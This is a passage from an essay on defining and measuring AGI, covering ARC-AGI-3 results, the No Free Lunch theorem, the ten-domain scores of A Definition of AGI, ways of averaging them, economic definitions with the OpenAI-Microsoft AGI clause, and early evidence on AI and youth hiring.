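| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the lowest score is 96.7%, well above the best score without it. This suggests that the model's main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out, rather than working it out.

Either harness is a reasonable choice for testing whether a model learns like a human. The human players had no notepad, but they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter seems closer to their situation. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. No model has done that yet. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the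 first to reach 100%, but Faisal gives its score with the standard harness as 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with less practice than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

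The records of play make it hard to dismiss this as guessing. The model invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. (The people in the study had no such tools, so that trial is not a fair comparison with them.)

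### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the ARC-AGI-3 test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the test consists of small, closed games in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

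GPT-6 Astra has seen vastly more text than any of the human players, presumably including descriptions of thousands of games. Its priors are therefore much larger than theirs, so under Chollet's formula, needing fewer actions does not automatically make it the more efficient learner. The games are meant to neutralise this advantage by relying only on basic concepts, but developers can still train models on similar games. When scores rise from under 1% to nearly 100% within a year, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain comes from better learning and how much from better preparation.

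The test also ends when the game does. The accountant has to learn for months, and remember in June what went wrong in January.

Still, this was real evidence of learning, and it removes one of the sceptics' arguments. When ARC Prize released the human data, it called the dataset the "receipt" for its claim that AGI did not exist yet. A model has now beaten the baseline from that data on nearly every level. ARC Prize gave its warning before this result, so it has not changed its standard in response, but its definition covers any human skill and its tests cover only a few. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test the invention of new ideas.

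### The No Free Lunch theorem

ARC Prize asks only for the skills that humans can acquire. A family of mathematical results known as the No Free Lunch theorem rules out a system that can learn anything whatsoever, at least on one reading of "anything". David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. In the version for learning, no method does better than any other on cases it has not seen when results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally.

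To see why, suppose a lamp is either lit or dark each day, and you have to predict the fourth day after seeing the first three. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible four-day histories. After seeing the lamp lit three times, a sensible forecaster predicts it will be lit again, and a contrarian predicts it will be dark. But every three-day beginning has two possible endings, one lit and one dark, so each forecaster is right in 8 of the 16 histories. A longer record doesn't help, because even after 99 days there are still two possible endings, and an average over all histories gives them equal weight.

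Majumdar correctly concludes that general learning is impossible without an assumption about which problems come up, because any learner that does well on some problems must do worse on others.

But the price is small if the other problems never arise. The theorem counts every possible lamp equally, and almost all long histories of the lamp have no pattern at all. Fewer than one in 500 of them can be described in a way that saves even ten binary digits. The world we live in isn't like this. Objects stay where people put them, sentences have grammar, and tomorrow usually resembles today. A learner that looks for simple patterns does well here, and the worlds in which it does badly are ones that nobody lives in. (Universal intelligence avoids the theorem in this way, by giving simple environments more weight.)

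The theorem also doesn't favor narrow systems over broad ones, because a narrow system like AlphaFold does no better than random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Majumdar's theorem about small changes in the mix of tasks is also easy to overstate, because the proof relies on a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, more than 4% of the mix has to change before the system stops meeting the definition.

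Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. This extends Rice's theorem, a classic result about the limits of what any single procedure can determine about the behavior of programs in general. It means a self-improving system could not rely on a perfect test for its own generality. People can still gather strong evidence about a particular system, just as engineers can verify particular programs even though no method could verify them all.

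### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field should stop aiming at generality. They first argue that humans, the usual model of general intelligence, are specialists. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we don't notice our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but plays poorly compared with an ordinary computer program.

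The example shows that humans have limited capability at chess, not that they are narrow. Carlsen can also cook dinner and give interviews, and the limit on his chess does not reduce the number of tasks he can do. A kind of task that people cannot do at all would be better evidence of narrowness. The paper's example is echolocation, which bats do far better than people. But people have built sonar, so even here their ability to learn and make tools has extended their range.

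The second argument is that generality is not feasible. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem and restate it as a point about energy, that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. The energy argument is different from the theorem, which holds even for a learner with unlimited energy. It also assumes that every task needs its own share, but a system that learns arithmetic once can use it in accounting, carpentry and physics.

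They do acknowledge that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, but they point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. They therefore expect a system that specialises in proteins to fold them better than one that also folds laundry. Recent evidence on proteins is mixed. OpenAI's general models have beaten specialised ones at some protein design tasks but remain far behind at predicting protein structures.

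Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. The researchers would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

This is a good goal, but it does not abandon generality, because a system that can learn to surpass people at every human task is more general than most definitions of AGI require. The proposal drops the requirement that one system have all these skills at once. A general learner could produce one specialist for proteins and another for laundry, much as a medical school turns similar students into surgeons and psychiatrists.

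The SAI measure needs more work because speed alone doesn't measure how many skills a system can learn or how good it eventually becomes at them. A system that nearly has a skill already will also acquire it quickly. Chollet's formula corrects for this by counting priors, but the SAI measure does not. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful.

In December 2025, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, supported by Elon Musk, replied that LeCun's side of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Hassabis, human brains are extremely general because, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction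 of all possible problems.

The comparison with a Turing machine doesn't show that people are generally intelligent. A desktop computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had enough time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. The "tiny sliver" objection is also weak, because nearly all the problems outside the sliver are like the patternless lamp, with nothing to learn and no reason to try. Within the range of problems that actually arise, people have learned to farm, sail, do algebra and land on the Moon. That ability is general enough for the word to be useful, even though it falls far short of universal.

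## Which human must a machine match, and at what?

Even if people are general enough to be the standard for AGI, a definition based on a capability threshold has to specify which people. Four human standards are in common use.

| Yardstick | What a system must do | What it does not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An average person | Ordinary mental tasks, such as following a film or remembering a new neighbour's name | Anything that takes special training |
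| A well-educated adult | Ordinary tasks, plus the mathematics, science, history and writing that a good education covers | The work of any particular profession |
| A skilled professional | Each kind of work about as well as a typical person trained in it | Outstanding work in any field |
| The best expert in every field | Whatever the leading physicist, novelist or lawyer can do | Anything beyond the best human work |

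A system usually has to meet each yardstick in every domain at once, which is much harder than matching the one person the yardstick seems to describe. Half of all adults are below the median at any given ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one adult in eleven would reach the median on all ten, assuming normal distributions. So a system that reaches the median in every domain is more well-rounded than a typical adult.

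No individual can meet the professional standard in every field, because a competent accountant can rarely also translate Japanese and design bridges. *Levels of AGI* uses this kind of standard when it compares systems with skilled adults. The expert standard is even harder to meet. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. Human experts score around 90%, but only in their own fields. Comparing a model's score on the whole exam with that 90% therefore means comparing one system with many specialists.

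The choice of standard also affects forecasts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) contrasts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought AGI was about a decade away, with Anthropic's Jack Clark, who expected AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. The forecasts are hard to compare because they may not be about the same kind of AI.

### A standard that most people fail

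The objection that a definition of AGI shouldn't exclude most humans applies most clearly to the expert standard. It also applies, less obviously, to "anything a human can do", which includes whatever any human has ever done, such as Einstein's physics. Even Einstein would fail this standard, because he could not do everything that other exceptional people can. A sceptic can then call AGI "human-level" and declare it far away because machines fall short of a level that no human reaches.

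The usual reply is that people of rare ability do much of the world's important work. Most adults will never discover a drug or build a large company, so a machine that matched most adults might not do these things either. Todd wrote that models were still weaker than human experts at especially important skills such as novel research and leading a company.

The reply gives a good reason to watch for exceptional machines, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires exceptional ability. A person who will never win a Nobel Prize can still cook, argue, budget and learn to drive. Someone who cares about Nobel-level work can specify it as a level of capability without claiming that everyone below it lacks general intelligence.

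A compromise is to compare the machine with a median person who has had a month of training in the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but nearly all of them could learn to play passably in a month. This standard includes what ordinary people can learn, so it covers a good deal of paid work without requiring genius, but it leaves out professions that take years to learn.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

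The most detailed capability-threshold definition compares machines with a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published it in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. They wanted to replace arguments about a vague word with a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it. Each broad ability contains narrow ones, such as induction or finding a path through a maze. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

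*A Definition of AGI* adapts the scheme into ten domains worth ten points each. The table gives an example task for each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in advanced school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
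| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a face two days after an introduction | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
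| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern can't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech against background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities worth a few points each, and a system usually earns the points by passing a threshold. For example, it gets both points for arithmetic if it correctly answers more than 95% of a standard set of word problems and the testers are satisfied that it has not memorised them. Where existing benchmarks are inadequate, testers can use better ones or judge the system's performance themselves, so two testers may give the same system somewhat different scores.

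The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. To get full marks for induction, a system must reach the 90th percentile of a human population on the pattern puzzles in Raven's Progressive Matrices, so about nine in ten of those people could not score 100% overall. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area. The objection to definitions that exclude most humans therefore applies here too.

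Weighting the ten domains equally keeps a system from scoring well on school subjects alone, but it produces some odd comparisons between narrower abilities. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat. Recognising speech is worth four, twice as much as deduction. The team defends equal weights as neutral about which abilities matter most in a machine, and accepts that other weights could be reasonable.

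### The missing memory

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests take place in a new session, so the system can't look back through the earlier conversation, and testers switch off external tools such as internet search. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user states a preference about punctuation, and a week later the testers check whether the system still follows it without a reminder.

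GPT-5 failed because it did not retain what it learned from one session to the next. Khoja and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering could probably close all the other gaps, but that this one needed a breakthrough about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition with 32 others, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the article he wrote with Hiscott, he said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

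The scores of 27% and 57% are for older models. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appears to be no published score for a newer model graded in the same way. A newer model would almost certainly score differently on some items. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to discover an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it stops working. The definition links this ability to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since matched or beaten people, at least with a harness that preserves its reasoning. But calculating a new total would require running the other tests as well.

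### When an average hides a zero

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would average 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would not remember its colleagues' names the next day. *A Definition of AGI* uses almost the same example to warn that its own total score can mislead, and recommends publishing the full profile of domain scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the scores. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

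M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean, and a high score in one domain can fully make up for a low score in another. Lowering *p* gives low scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence.

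Here are the results for the forgetful system and for one that scores 90% in every domain.

| Average | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | All ten domains at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, *p* = 1 | 90% | 90% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 81% | 90% |
| Geometric mean, *p* = 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Harmonic mean, *p* = −1 | 0% | 90% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | About 36% | 90% |

The geometric mean is zero because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. The last row is Fourati's coherence score, which avoids choosing a single value of *p* by averaging over the whole range. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (The calculation starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, the figure in the first version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

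Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but this figure has no real meaning. It comes entirely from replacing every zero with one millionth, which keeps the formula working when *p* is negative. With a true zero, the geometric mean is 0%, while the coherence score would fall only to about 22%.

A coherence score correctly penalises the forgetful system, but it depends heavily on how the abilities are divided. Suppose we combine storing and retrieving long-term memories into a single domain, as older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory did. GPT-5 then scores 4 out of 20 for memory, or 20%, and no domain is at zero. The geometric mean rises from zero to about 54% across the nine remaining domains, although the model has not changed. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%.

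Dividing the domains more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every narrow ability has equal weight. However, a geometric mean treats a zero for a narrow ability as a complete lack of that ability, when it often means only that the system missed a pass mark. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, which requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, but Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of one of them, where people average 88.9%.

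Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results (about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model) than its arithmetic mean is. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match. The resemblance also depended on the date. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which does not imply that its abilities had become 90% coherent.

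The underlying disagreement is about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses, which depends on the task. A model can use a long conversation record as a substitute for memory, or a search engine as a substitute for reliable recall. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They may be adequate for a job that lasts an afternoon, and people use notebooks for the same reason, but they become less adequate when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. With an arithmetic mean, a high score on one ability can always offset a low score on another, while with a geometric mean, a zero on any ability makes the overall score zero. Since neither rule fits every task, an average can't replace looking at the score for each ability.

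### Why the profile is jagged

GPT-5's scores range from zero to full marks. Training partly explains this unevenness, since models do best at knowledge, writing and mathematics, where developers have enormous amounts of data. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that audio lagged partly because the big companies gave it lower priority.

A weakness in one ability can also look like a weakness in another. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. With text, the models beat most people, so their low scores on the picture version probably came more from poor vision than from poor reasoning.

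AI models still make mistakes in visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

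The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four attempts. But they succeeded all four times in only 85.8% of families on average. Kelly and colleagues rightly conclude that ordinary scores hide a lack of reliability, although the drop is about what random errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. The best models can handle every family but seem to make occasional slips on easy tasks. Such slips still matter to anyone who needs a long series of steps to go right.

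Jaggedness, like measured generality, depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard were a computer, people would look jagged, with excellent vision and very poor arithmetic.

Some definitions of AGI require a system to match people in all domains. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system meets such a definition only when its weakest ability reaches the human level, and its other abilities may keep improving until then. The first machine to match a well-educated adult at everything will therefore probably be far better than any adult at most things.

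### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the idea of a human level is a mistake. They object to what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which we can rank all minds on one line, with narrow AI below people, AGI beside them and superintelligence above.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and an agent can be good with some and hopeless with others. Scoring intelligence with a single number requires listing the types of task, weighting them and combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any such formula, an equally plausible one would give a very different answer. They regard a precise score as just as arbitrary when the formula, like Fourati's, gives a low total for a serious weakness.

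Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the standard does not solve the problem because humans have blind spots too, a point Goldfeder and colleagues also make. For example, we learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". The second term refers to strengths and weaknesses unlike ours and does not imply that the system is less intelligent.

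No single ranking of intelligence is uniquely correct, but some comparisons don't need one. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, so no choice of weights for those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as with GPT-5 and a person. Which of them is more intelligent then depends on which abilities count and how much.

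Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two have different architectures. Their argument doesn't establish this, because an AI with extremely uneven abilities could still eventually surpass people at everything they do.

Their advice about testing is more persuasive. A single bizarre failure shows that a system has a blind spot, and testers then need to find out how large it is. Image-recognition programs can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, and critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Blind spots are a problem for Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI, which even an outstanding strange intelligence might never pass, because teams search for months for any ordinary task that the system fails.

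### Can a test for people measure a machine?

Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them AGI, because a machine may be good at such puzzles without having the wider abilities that go with that skill in people.

*A Definition of AGI* partly accepts this. It notes that reasoning tests predict people's other abilities well but may not do so for AI, and so gives reasoning no extra weight. That addresses how much a result on one test tells us about other abilities, but not the possibility that the test measures something different in AI than in people.

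One of its own tests, for example, uses the Stroop task to measure how quickly a system can name things. People see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. They slow down because they can't help reading the word. A system passes if the conflict slows it by less than 90 milliseconds. In a person, a small delay may reflect control over automatic reading. A program that detects colours but can't read would have no delay, so it would pass whether or not it could name objects.

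Memorisation causes a more common problem. A student who gets the top grade in a chemistry exam has probably learned some chemistry, because few people could get that grade just by memorising past papers. A model, however, may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Under the definition, testers should therefore rephrase questions and try new ones.

Human tests are still useful despite these problems. A system that can summarise many different stories a week after reading them has a useful kind of memory, whether or not it works like ours. Such tests are more convincing when we care about the task itself than when the task is a stand-in for something else, as with the pattern puzzles in an IQ test. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from an hour of puzzles because they know how human abilities are correlated, but testers have to check many more of a machine's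 abilities directly.

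## Can AGI be defined by the work it does?

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a machine does. Employers take a similar approach when they check whether an accountant's accounts are right, usually without testing the accountant's memory or visual processing. This approach avoids the worry that a test designed for people measures something different in a machine. But an economic definition has to specify which work counts and how to add it up, and whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend heavily on both.

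### Four economic definitions

The oldest of the four comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the pioneers who preferred the term "human-level AI". He claimed in 2005 that if human-level AI existed, machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) quotes this claim and adopts it as a practical goal for AGI research. Nilsson's lecture slides on this "employment test" list jobs including housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so the test covers physical work. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the test as harder than two others, one requiring a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house and the other requiring it to earn a university degree by attending classes.

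Nilsson claimed that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid tasks, but those tasks might also be automated without it, by thousands of special-purpose machines. Nilsson therefore argued against building such machines and in favour of general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs. The employment test is about generality as much as work, since one system has to be able to learn all the jobs.

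OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This sets a higher standard of performance, because matching people is not enough. It is vaguer about quantity, since "most" could refer to most tasks, most jobs or most of the money that people earn. The plural "systems" also leaves room for a collection of narrow programs. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the two companies' 2019 contract has nearly the same wording but refers to "a highly autonomous system", which rules out such a collection.

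*Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) gives a more exact version. An AGI could do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, apart from those that involve handling physical objects. It would need very little instruction, perhaps a single example, and would be competitive with an average human professional in quality, speed and cost. Togelius, who has written a book about AGI, thinks this is the most defensible definition available but still rejects it.

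The fourth definition is based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a news report about a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as supplementing the charter's definition rather than replacing it.

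| Definition | What it counts | How much a system must do | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Paid tasks, and the jobs one system could learn | Most tasks, and any of thousands of jobs | Included |
| OpenAI's charter | "Economically valuable work", in no stated unit | Most of it, better than people | Not excluded |
| Togelius's version | Economically important tasks | About 90%, as well and as cheaply as an average professional | Excluded |
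| The reported 2023 agreement | Profit | About $100 billion | Irrelevant |

### Ninety per cent of the tasks and none of the jobs

Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time. System A can do nine of the tasks in every job. System B can do every task in nine of the jobs and none in the tenth. Both can do 90 of the 100 tasks, but B can take over nine whole jobs, while A can't take over any.

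Suppose that each job pays $100 a day. Employers value the one task that A can't do, such as dealing with an angry client, at $55, and each of the other nine at $5. B can do every task in the jobs it can do, so how the $100 is split among tasks doesn't affect its score.

| Share that the system can do | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Whole jobs | 0% | 90% |
| Value of the work | 45% | 90% |

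Both systems are AGI under Togelius's definition if they are also quick and cheap enough. System A is AGI under OpenAI's charter if "most" means most tasks, but not if it means most jobs or most of the value.

People can lose their jobs to A even if it can't do a whole job. Suppose ten people at a firm have the same job, and each spends 90% of the day on tasks that A can do and the rest dealing with angry clients. The firm could give A those tasks, keep one person to deal with all the angry clients, and dismiss the other nine. Or the lower cost might bring in ten times as many clients, in which case all ten people would stay and deal with angry clients all day. A's abilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs.

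AI researchers' forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164.

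The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Slow adoption can't explain it, since both questions were about feasibility. Perhaps people thought of tasks as separate exercises, but thought of an occupation as also including everything that connects them. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap is a good reason to ask whether someone predicting AGI is thinking of tasks or occupations.

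### The AGI clause

For nearly seven years, the commercial partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on a definition of AGI. Willison traces this arrangement to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "pre-AGI technologies". Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's rule that OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI.

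So OpenAI had a financial reason to conclude that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had one to deny it. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model. The charter's definition would have been little help in that dispute, because it doesn't list the work, specify which people AGI must outperform or describe a test.

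A profit figure can at least be measured, and it makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI's technology could pay them in full. But it is very little guide to a machine's abilities. If one company invented a system that could do every office job, and sold it at a high price, it could make $100 billion. If five competitors released identical systems the next month, they might push the price down until nobody made much profit. By this definition, the system would then stop being AGI, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Conversely, a program that only chose advertisements could qualify as AGI if enough companies bought it.

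The reported wording is also open to dispute because it refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have to estimate what a system could earn before it had earned it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October of that year. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. The verdict still mattered, though less than before:

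- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the announcement gave the panel no standard to apply. Experts who disagreed about whether "most work" meant most tasks or most jobs could have reached opposite verdicts on system A in good faith.

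The heads of both companies had already expressed doubts about the term. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the October agreement. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. This does little to solve the problem, because OpenAI could then choose a definition that its system already meets.

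On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They dropped both in a new agreement announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026). Under that agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

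The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. Field (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* and adds that the expert panel has been dropped too. In September 2026, OpenAI's president could therefore speak of AGI as having arrived without affecting what the company owed Microsoft.

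The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, so the end of the clause doesn't prove that economic definitions are unworkable. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to sell its products through rival cloud providers, and Field reports that it was preparing to go public. Still, the companies had expert lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, and they chose to replace the clause with a date and a maximum sum, which are easy to check without deciding what a machine can do.

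### What AI could do and what employers use it for

An economic definition of AGI can refer to the work a system could do or to the work it has taken over. OpenAI's charter is most naturally read as referring to the work a system could do, which fits Google DeepMind's principle that potential is enough. News about jobs is evidence about the work systems have taken over, which also depends on adoption, because a system has no effect on jobs until employers use it.

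The most direct evidence about potential comes from benchmarks of paid work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Patwardhan and colleagues in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Those systems are now well behind the frontier, so the figure probably understates what AI could do in late 2026. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark consists of tasks someone has defined in advance, so it can measure how many tasks a system can do but can't distinguish system A from system B.

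Economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the French central bank, estimated the potential of AI across a whole economy. According to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*, they had agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 rate 16,740 job skills from 0 to 5 on how well the generative AI of April 2026 could perform each skill alone. They then lowered the ratings of tasks that need human contact or expertise gained through experience. On the resulting scale of "exposure" from 0 to 100, accounting staff scored 99, secretaries 94 and childminders 1. An accounting assistant's exposure was about four times that of a finance director, although the two spend equal time at a computer.

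These ratings are an AI model's opinion about AI, which is weaker evidence than a test. But Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that they correlate strongly with data on how people use AI.

Many firms use generative AI, but few use it heavily. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using it in early 2026, mainly in support functions, and that 31% of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains. Alliancy reports that about 600 of the some 6,000 firms whose hiring the economists studied described their use as intensive.

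Three studies from 2026 look for AI's effects on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The Banque de France and HEC Paris studied hiring in more than 1,500 French occupations (reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*). Statistics Canada used labour force surveys going back to 2006 (reported in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). All three compare young people in jobs that AI might affect with young people in other jobs, starting from around ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

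| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Change in employment to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Change in permanent hires to March 2026 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
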